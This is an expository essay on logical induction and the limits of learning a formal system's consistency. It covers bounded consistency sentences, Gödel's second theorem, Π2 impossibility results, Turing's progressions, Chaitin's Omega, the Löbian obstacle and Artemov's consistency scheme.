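This is close to what the earlier estimate of m tried to do, which was to estimate the probability of consistency from a record of similar systems. But that estimate used five systems, all refuted, whereas the theorem assumes an endless list on which every bounded question eventually gets an answer, whether or not there is a contradiction. This removes the sampling bias in the historical record, because the inductor also gets the results for systems that pass.

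The list can still mislead if similar systems succeed or fail together. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can predict. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence beforehand, but it will look much too low after a long block of true sentences and much too high after an even longer block of false ones. Systems of axioms could behave like this too, since one paradox can refute a whole family of them.

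### How a failed search changes the price

The prices of a logical inductor reflect evidence because some traders have done better than others. One trader might bet that each new Con(T, f(n)) is true, and another that a contradiction is about to appear. As the deductive process verifies each sentence, the first trader gains money to stake on later ones, while the second uses up its budget. This is induction from instances, each of which is a proof that no contradiction exists up to a certain length.

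Another result, *no expected net update*, helps show what happens when a search finds nothing. If a program can quickly write out a list of sentences, then as n grows, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches the price the inductor expects it to have on a given later day.

Suppose the sentence Con(Tₙ, f(n)) costs 70 cents today, and the market's prices imply a 10% chance that a contradiction will turn up by a later day. If one does, the price will then be almost zero. The average later price has to be about 70 cents, so the average price in the 90% of cases without a contradiction must be about 0.70/0.90, or 78 cents.

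The formula for c and m also gives 0.78. Here c is 0.70, which leaves 30 cents of doubt today. Of that, 10 cents is for contradictions that would have turned up by the later day, so m is 20/30, or about 0.67. This value of m follows from the inductor's prices and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

This answers the objection that probability theory can't register the evidence, which holds only for coherent reasoners. A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the limit, so before then it can still learn from a failed search. Hacking, Garber and Gaifman's rules allowed a reasoner almost any probabilities before a proof, but a logical inductor's probabilities must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could use.

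Prices must also reflect patterns among several sentences. Suppose that for each system on a list, the base theory proves that exactly one row of a table like Nora's is right. The prices of the rows must add up to about $1 for all but finitely many tables, even while nobody knows which row is right.

### No guarantee for any particular day

These results all describe behavior as the number of days grows without limit, and none of them determines the price on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change all its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to zero on day 23, or price Con(ZFC, f(n)) at one cent for the first million years. The criterion therefore allows a logical inductor that has processed a century of mathematics to give almost any probability to the claim that ZFC has no contradiction of up to a million symbols.

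Bayes' theorem can also fail badly while a reasoner is still learning. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who has not yet learned how "and" works and who, on day 17, gives "A and B" a probability of 0.12 but B only 0.01. The usual formula would then put the probability of A given B at 1,200%. They cap such values at 100%, but capping does not make them a better measure of evidence.

It would help to know how many days to wait before trusting the prices. However, no computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price of the theorem stays within that margin of $1. If there were one, we could use it to decide whether any sentence S is a theorem, by doing two things at once:

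- Search for a proof of S. If S is a theorem, the search succeeds.
- Watch for a price of S that is still too low after the day that the function gives. If S is not a theorem, its price settles somewhere below $1, so for a small enough margin we will eventually see this.

Sooner or later one of these would give the answer, and no machine can decide in general what a system with enough arithmetic proves.

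The construction also doesn't determine the early prices. It works with any ordering of the traders, and those near the top have more weight, so two inductors with different orderings can disagree for a long time. The ordering plays much the same role as the starting probability c. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and its running time abysmal. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but has been useful as a theoretical model.

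The advantage over Putnam and Gold appears only on lists in which a new system comes up every day, which is a further problem for anyone who wants to know about one system, as the forum poster did. If every entry on the list is ZFC, the theorem about inconsistent systems implies only that if ZFC is inconsistent, the price of "ZFC is inconsistent" will eventually approach $1. The method of Putnam and Gold guarantees that too. One can include ZFC in a longer list of different systems, but the theorem allows finitely many mistakes, and one of them could be about ZFC.

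Recent work hasn't removed these limits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should treat statements it has neither proved nor refuted, and still describes it in terms of daily prices and a slow deductive process. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to the probabilities a language model gives at a single moment. For a finite set of statements with known logical relations, it calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with bets of limited total size.

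We can apply this measure to Nora when she gives Con(T, 1000) a probability of 0.9 and Con(T, 500) only 0.8. If bets are limited to one share in total, a bettor can buy half a share in Con(T, 500) for 40 cents and sell half a share in Con(T, 1000) for 45 cents. Con(T, 500) is true whenever Con(T, 1000) is, so the bettor can always cover the payment and keep at least 5 cents. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this measure detects the mistake on the day she makes it. But the certain profit would be zero if she gave both sentences 0.1 or both 0.99, so the measure doesn't show how probable a contradiction is.

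## What no such reasoner can reach

A logical inductor becomes confident that a consistent system T has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable f. But if the inductor gets its theorems from T, it never becomes certain of Con(T), the statement that no proof of any length in T leads to a contradiction. More computing time corrects the inductor's early mistakes but doesn't remove this uncertainty.

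### From each length to all lengths

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T is consistent, the price of every sentence converges to a limit. The limit is $1 only for sentences that T proves and $0 only for sentences that T refutes, a property they call *non-dogmatism*. By Gödel's second theorem, T doesn't prove Con(T), so the limit for Con(T) is below $1.

To see why, consider a trader who bets on "T is inconsistent". It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than a dollar. If the price tended to zero, the trader would keep collecting shares forever. Because T never refutes "T is inconsistent", on every day some way of marking sentences true or false fits the theorems released so far and makes each share worth $1. The trader's possible winnings would therefore grow without limit on a stake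 of one dollar, which the logical induction criterion forbids. So the price cannot tend to zero.

Every share this trader buys is worthless, because T is consistent. The criterion still counts the shares as possibly valuable, because T never proves that they are worthless.

Suppose the price of Con(T) settles at 90 cents. T proves Con(T, n) for each ordinary number n, so the price of each of those sentences settles at $1. The other ten cents must therefore be for contradictions whose length is a non-standard number, greater than every ordinary number.

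The axioms of arithmetic can't exclude numbers larger than every ordinary number. We can add a new name, c, and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms. If it uses none of the new ones beyond c > 1,000, for example, then all the axioms it uses are true when c stands for 1,001. So no proof from these axioms can end in a contradiction, and a consistent set of axioms always has some structure in which they all hold. That structure contains the ordinary numbers and, beyond them, whatever c names. In a structure where T's axioms hold and Con(T) fails, the code of the "proof" of 0 = 1 is also larger than every ordinary number. T's axioms don't rule out such a proof, even though nobody could write it down.

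The remaining doubt may be tiny. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a constant that depends on the inductor. If k were 1,000, this minimum would be far too small to matter. But it is only a minimum, so the theorem doesn't rule out an inductor whose price settles at 60 cents. Because the price settles somewhere, there is a day after which all further failed searches together move it by less than a cent.

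For some consistent systems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to Con(T) goes to 0. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is T, but T proves its own inconsistency. An inductor over T therefore assigns a probability tending to 1 to the false statement that T is inconsistent. Yet for every computable f, the probability it assigns on day n to Con(T, f(n)), the statement that no proof of length f(n) or less derives a contradiction in T, also tends to 1.

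### Why a better method can't remove the doubt

Logical induction does not approach certainty about every true universal sentence, but perhaps another method could. Abram Demski hoped for such a method, though his own approach, which uses random theories, has the same limitation. A random theory can contain the sentence "T has a contradiction" without conflicting with any of the bounded sentences Con(T, n), so the share of theories that contain it never drops below some fixed minimum. A method without this limitation would approach certainty that each consistent system is consistent, which would be a way around Gödel's second theorem.

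The method of Putnam and Gold is enough if we care only about universal sentences, since it gives every true one a probability of 1 from the start. The difficulty is fitting these probabilities together with those for other sentences.

The next level of complexity consists of the Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every number x there is a number y that passes some mechanical test." One example is "there are infinitely many twin primes," which means that for every x there is a pair of twin primes above x. Checking cases can neither prove nor refute a sentence like this, because a pair that hasn't turned up might still do so.

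In July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about these sentences at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a reasoner's probabilities converge to 1 on true universal sentences and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 sentences have "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities".

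One way to prove a result of this kind starts with two assumptions about a computer that outputs probabilities for sentences every day. First, the probability of each true universal sentence tends to 1. Second, whenever the probability of a sentence A tends to 1, the probability of anything A provably implies also tends to 1, and the probability of anything A provably excludes tends to 0.

1. If a Π2 sentence is false, there is some x for which no y passes the test. "No y passes for this x" is a true universal sentence, so its probability tends to 1. It excludes the Π2 sentence, whose probability therefore tends to 0.
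2. Gödel's coding lets us write a sentence D about the computer's own output: "For every k ≥ 1, there is a day after day k on which the probability of D is below 1/k." This is a Π2 sentence.
3. Suppose D is false. Then for some k, its probability is at least 1/k on every day after day k. But D is a false Π2 sentence, so by the first step its probability tends to 0. Both can't be right, so D is true.
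4. Since D is true, its probability falls below 1/2, below 1/1,000 and below every other positive number. If it settles at all, it settles at 0.

D can be short, since it only has to contain the computer's program and a few lines of logic. If the computer's probabilities settle, it ends up certain that D is false, even though D is true.

A variation on this argument gives a stronger conclusion. If we also require that the probability of every sentence settles to a limit and that these limits are coherent, then no computer can meet all our requirements.

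Let E be the sentence "the probability of E on day N is below 0.5", where N is the first day from which no two of E's probabilities ever differ by more than 0.1. There is such a day if E's probabilities settle. Given N, a short calculation shows whether E is true. The only fact about N that a finite calculation can't establish is that E's probabilities stay within 0.1 of each other from then on. This is a true universal sentence, so its probability tends to 1, and by coherence the probability of E must then tend to 1 if E is true and to 0 if E is false. But if E is true, its probability was below 0.5 on day N and can't end up above 0.6. If E is false, its probability was at least 0.5 on day N and can't end up below 0.4. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no such computer.

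The prices of a logical inductor over a consistent system settle and are coherent in the limit. For some true universal sentences, they must therefore stay below $1, as must the probabilities from any other computable method with these two properties. A reasoner can avoid this only by giving up one of the properties. A suggestion from the same workshop was to draw only universal sentences at random and let the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1. Such a reasoner could give D a low probability without giving its negation a high one. That is a milder failure, but the reasoner would have no real opinion about many sentences.

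### Climbing by adding axioms

An agent that can't learn Con(T) with certainty could simply adopt it as an axiom. It could then keep climbing the ladder of consistency axioms from Turing's thesis, published in 1939:

- Stage 0 is Peano arithmetic.
- Each later finite stage adds the axiom that the stage before it is consistent.
- Stage ω contains everything in all the finite stages.
- Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent, and the ladder continues through larger ordinals.

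Turing proved that every true universal sentence, including Con(S) for every consistent system S, has a proof at stage ω + 1. Stage ω has infinitely many axioms, so we can describe it only by giving a program that lists them. Different programs can list the same axioms, and Turing's proof depends on which program we choose.

A simplified version of his trick uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 onwards is the sum of two primes. A program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and at its n-th step it also checks whether 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes. If so, it lists the next consistency axiom, and if not, it lists 0 = 1. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of stage ω. Peano arithmetic can prove that if the conjecture is false, the program lists 0 = 1 and the listed system is inconsistent. Adding the axiom that the listed system is consistent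 therefore gives a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

The proof is valid, but we learn nothing from it that we didn't assume. We can know that the program lists stage ω only if we already know that Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the program lists a contradiction, and the final axiom is false too. Turing's own construction is more intricate, because his programs list stages instead of axioms, but the answer is built into it in the same way. A commenter in the forum exchange seems to have had this in mind when they wrote that the ladder stops at ω + 1, and that there is no unique way of reaching it. The ladder doesn't strictly stop there, since one can always add another consistency axiom, but no later stage is needed for any universal sentence.

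In 1962 Solomon Feferman studied such ladders in general, which he called progressions, and tried axioms stronger than consistency axioms. Consistency axioms are universal sentences, and adding true universal sentences to Peano arithmetic never yields all the true Π2 sentences. Under one of Feferman's axioms, if a system proves each case of a statement about numbers, the statement holds for all numbers. With such axioms, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage. Here too, the difficulty is knowing which programs describe real stages.

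### Can experience tell the agent which axioms to add?

In the Goldbach example, the forum post's agent can observe the consequences of consistency axioms by searching the listed system for contradictions. But the program lists 0 = 1 only if some even number is a counterexample to the conjecture. So the search gives the agent no evidence about the conjecture that it couldn't get by checking even numbers directly, and the axiom at stage ω + 1 adds none.

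With a plain program that lists only the consistency axioms, the agent has less to fear, but experience still isn't its reason for accepting later stages. If it believes that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are *true*, it must accept stage 1, because true theorems can't contradict each other. The theorems of stage 1 are then true as well, and so on. If it believes only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't get past stage 1 in this way, because adding a true consistency axiom to a consistent system can produce a contradiction, as it does for the system that wrongly proves its own inconsistency. Failing to find a contradiction supports consistency much better than it supports truth, so the agent would need some other reason to accept the later stages.

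Another commenter raised a more general objection, based on a number that Gregory Chaitin called Omega. As a smaller case, suppose you have 100 programs and want to know which of them halt. A full list of answers takes 100 bits, but you only need to know how many halt, which takes seven. If the number is 37, you can run all the programs in parallel until 37 have halted, and you then know that the rest never will.

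Omega does the same for all programs at once. It is the probability that a universal machine halts when each bit of its program is chosen by a coin toss, in a format where no complete program is the beginning of another. If you know that Omega begins 0.101 in binary, you know it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. You can then run all programs side by side and add each one's probability to a running total when it halts. The total eventually reaches 0.625. Any three-bit program that hasn't halted by then never will, because it would add 1/8 and take the total to at least 0.75. In general, the first n bits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Since a program that searches T for a contradiction halts only if T is inconsistent, enough bits of Omega would determine whether any system we care about is consistent.

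The commenter pointed out that an agent that runs programs and sees which halt gets only lower bounds on Omega. An upper bound would require knowing that many programs never halt, and no computable source of data could supply that knowledge in general. So unless the agent's environment contains something uncomputable, such as a device that always answers correctly whether a program halts, the agent shouldn't expect to gain any more bits. Even with such a device, the agent could never check the answer "this program never halts". It would have to trust the device because nobody had caught it in a mistake, much as one might trust a formal system because nobody has found a contradiction in it.

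This objection is correct about *knowing* the bits but weaker against a progressive method. The agent's lower bound keeps rising towards Omega, so the bound's first n bits eventually become correct and stay correct, although the agent can't tell when this has happened. Before then, it may declare that some program never halts and later see it halt. The post's author said that the agent would only raise probabilities, and the commenter's argument doesn't rule that out. But the argument about the sentence E limits how far the probabilities can rise. An agent whose probabilities settle and are coherent in the limit can't approach certainty about every true consistency axiom.

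A logical inductor handles the ladder more modestly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a computer can list a set of sentences that are jointly consistent with the inductor's theory, the inductor's limiting probability that they are all true is above zero. By contrast, a reasoner that gave each of infinitely many axioms an independent 50% chance would give them zero chance of all being true. So if stage ω is consistent, an inductor over Peano arithmetic gives it a limiting probability above zero. They also show that conditioning an inductor on a new axiom produces an inductor for the enlarged system. The agent can therefore suppose Con(T), reason from it, and return to its earlier probabilities if the supposition turns out badly. But if T doesn't refute Con(T), the agent could equally well condition on "T is inconsistent". That also gives a consistent system, and no theorem of T will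 show that the choice was wrong.

### Trusting one large ordinal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that a reasoner needs to take only two things on faith. The first is that the prior probability that induction works isn't absurdly small. The second is that some particular large ordinal is well-ordered, which means that every descending sequence below it ends. The second assumption follows Gentzen, who proved Peano arithmetic consistent by assuming that ε₀ is well-ordered. Larger ordinals serve stronger systems in the same way. Since a large ordinal contains the smaller ones, a single assumption about it can replace separate assumptions about the smaller ordinals.

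This assumption is economical, but it has two disadvantages as evidence. A single short proof of 0 = 1 would refute a system's consistency, whereas no finite observation can show that a descent goes on forever, so the assumption is harder to test than the consistency claims it is supposed to support. It also has to refer to the ordinal through a computable ordering of the whole numbers, as Yudkowsky accepted when commenters pointed out that ordinals are well-ordered by definition. As with Turing's stages, its value as evidence depends on whether the program that computes the ordering really describes what we think it does. Nobody has yet found a useful description of an ordinal that would do for ZFC what ε₀ does for Peano arithmetic.

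One could try to reach a large ordinal by small steps instead. *Enumerating Infinity* (2009) describes a way to do this using Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth for the ones below it. You start by accepting the ordinal 1, then accept every ordinal that Peano arithmetic proves to be well defined, along with the corresponding levels of the hierarchy. These stronger languages give you more ordinals, which give you more levels. According to the post, this process stops somewhere in the same sense that counting stops somewhere.

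In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently found that in a closely related process, where you may use an ordinal only after an earlier stage has proved it well-ordered, you never reach an ordinal called Γ₀. A person who understands why may well be willing to accept Γ₀ too, but the permitted steps don't justify doing so.

Yudkowsky doesn't regard the need for faith as final. He suggests that confidence in ZFC could grow because it has passed tests that it would have had a substantial probability of failing if it were inconsistent. This requires m to be well below 1, so his proposal relies on the same kind of evidence as the forum post.

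### When the reasoner's own system is inconsistent

All the guarantees for logical inductors assume that the system supplying their theorems is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process, but they don't say what the criterion requires if the process outputs a contradiction. We can work this out from their definition.

On any day, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems released so far. The trader exploits the market only if these values rise without limit. Suppose that by day 1,000 the process has released both 0 = 1 and its negation.

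1. No marking can make both sentences true, so there are no possible values on day 1,000. Released theorems are never withdrawn, so there are none on any later day either.
2. Only the first 999 days can therefore contribute possible values.
3. On each of those days, the trader holds a finite number of shares, each worth between nothing and $1. Its possible values for that day lie within a finite range, and 999 finite ranges have a highest point.
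4. The possible values therefore don't rise without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

This holds for every trader and any prices. So if the inductor's own system is inconsistent, *every* computable sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion. A program that prices every sentence at 37 cents forever is a logical inductor, and so is one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero. The criterion allows any computable prices before the contradiction appears, even if that takes a trillion years.

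Over an inconsistent base theory, then, coherence asks for something impossible, while the logical induction criterion asks for nothing.

Until the contradiction appears, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct behaves just as it would if the same theorems had come from a consistent process, because its probabilities on a given day depend only on the theorems released by then. It may well give a high probability to the claim that its own system has no contradiction of up to a million symbols. But that probability would be no evidence that the system is consistent, because the theorems released so far could have come from either a consistent or an inconsistent system.

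This is a reason to give an inductor a weak base theory. If it uses Peano arithmetic to assess ZFC, a contradiction in ZFC doesn't undermine it, and its theorems about inconsistent systems still apply. But its assessment is then only as reliable as Peano arithmetic, and using it to assess Peano arithmetic as well doesn't remove that dependence.

### Trusting one's future self

Logical inductors do trust themselves in another sense. Consider the probability an inductor gives a sentence today, on the supposition that it will give that sentence a probability above 80% a year from now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as time goes on, these conditional probabilities tend to be at least about 80%. The inductor treats its later probabilities as better informed, which seems right, since it will have seen more theorems by then.

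This is much harder for agents that rely on proof. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. When P is 0 = 1, the quoted statement means that 0 = 1 isn't provable, so a system that proves this about itself also proves 0 = 1. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting *Löbian obstacle*, which is that an agent can't consistently trust reasoning systems more powerful than itself.

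The obstacle matters for the agent in the forum post, which was supposed to prove things about a successor with stronger axioms and then hand over control. One commenter objected that an agent able to do this must already be stronger than the successor, so it would gain nothing. The post's author replied that the successor would learn faster from the same data. Faster learning may be a good reason to build the successor, but it doesn't make the stronger axioms safe.

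An inductor avoids the obstacle because its trust is approximate and applies to its later prices, not to everything its system proves. For the same reason, its trust doesn't help with consistency. The theorem assumes that the inductor's system is consistent, so it can't be a reason to believe that the system is consistent. A market that prices every sentence at $1 forever has complete trust in its future prices, and it satisfies the criterion if its system is inconsistent.

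### Proving consistency one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency if we state consistency in the right way. He replaces the single sentence Con(PA) with a scheme, an infinite list of sentences. The list has one sentence for each sequence of formulas, stating that the sequence isn't a proof of 0 = 1.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these sentences has an easy proof, which checks the sequence line by line. Artemov wants a more informative and more uniform proof. Any given proof contains only finitely many formulas, so there is a limit to their layers of "for every number" and "there is a number". Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences at once, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed number of layers. It can then show that the axioms used in the given proof are true and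 that the rules lead only from truths to truths, so the proof can't end in 0 = 1, which is false. A mechanical procedure produces this argument for any proof we choose, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works.

This is correct mathematics. Artemov holds that it is also what the mathematician David Hilbert was looking for in the 1920s, when he asked for a proof that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Artemov has a point about what we want to know, since anyone worried about Peano arithmetic is worried about proofs that somebody could write down, at least in principle. The scheme covers each of those and leaves out the non-standard ones.

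The usual reply is that the scheme isn't Con(PA). Proving each case separately doesn't prove that all cases hold, and here Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement. The same gap keeps the inductor's price for Con(T) below $1 while its price for every Con(T, n) tends to $1.

For anyone who really doubts Peano arithmetic, a more serious objection applies to any system's proof of its own consistency. Even if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would still prove both all of Artemov's scheme and that his procedure always works.
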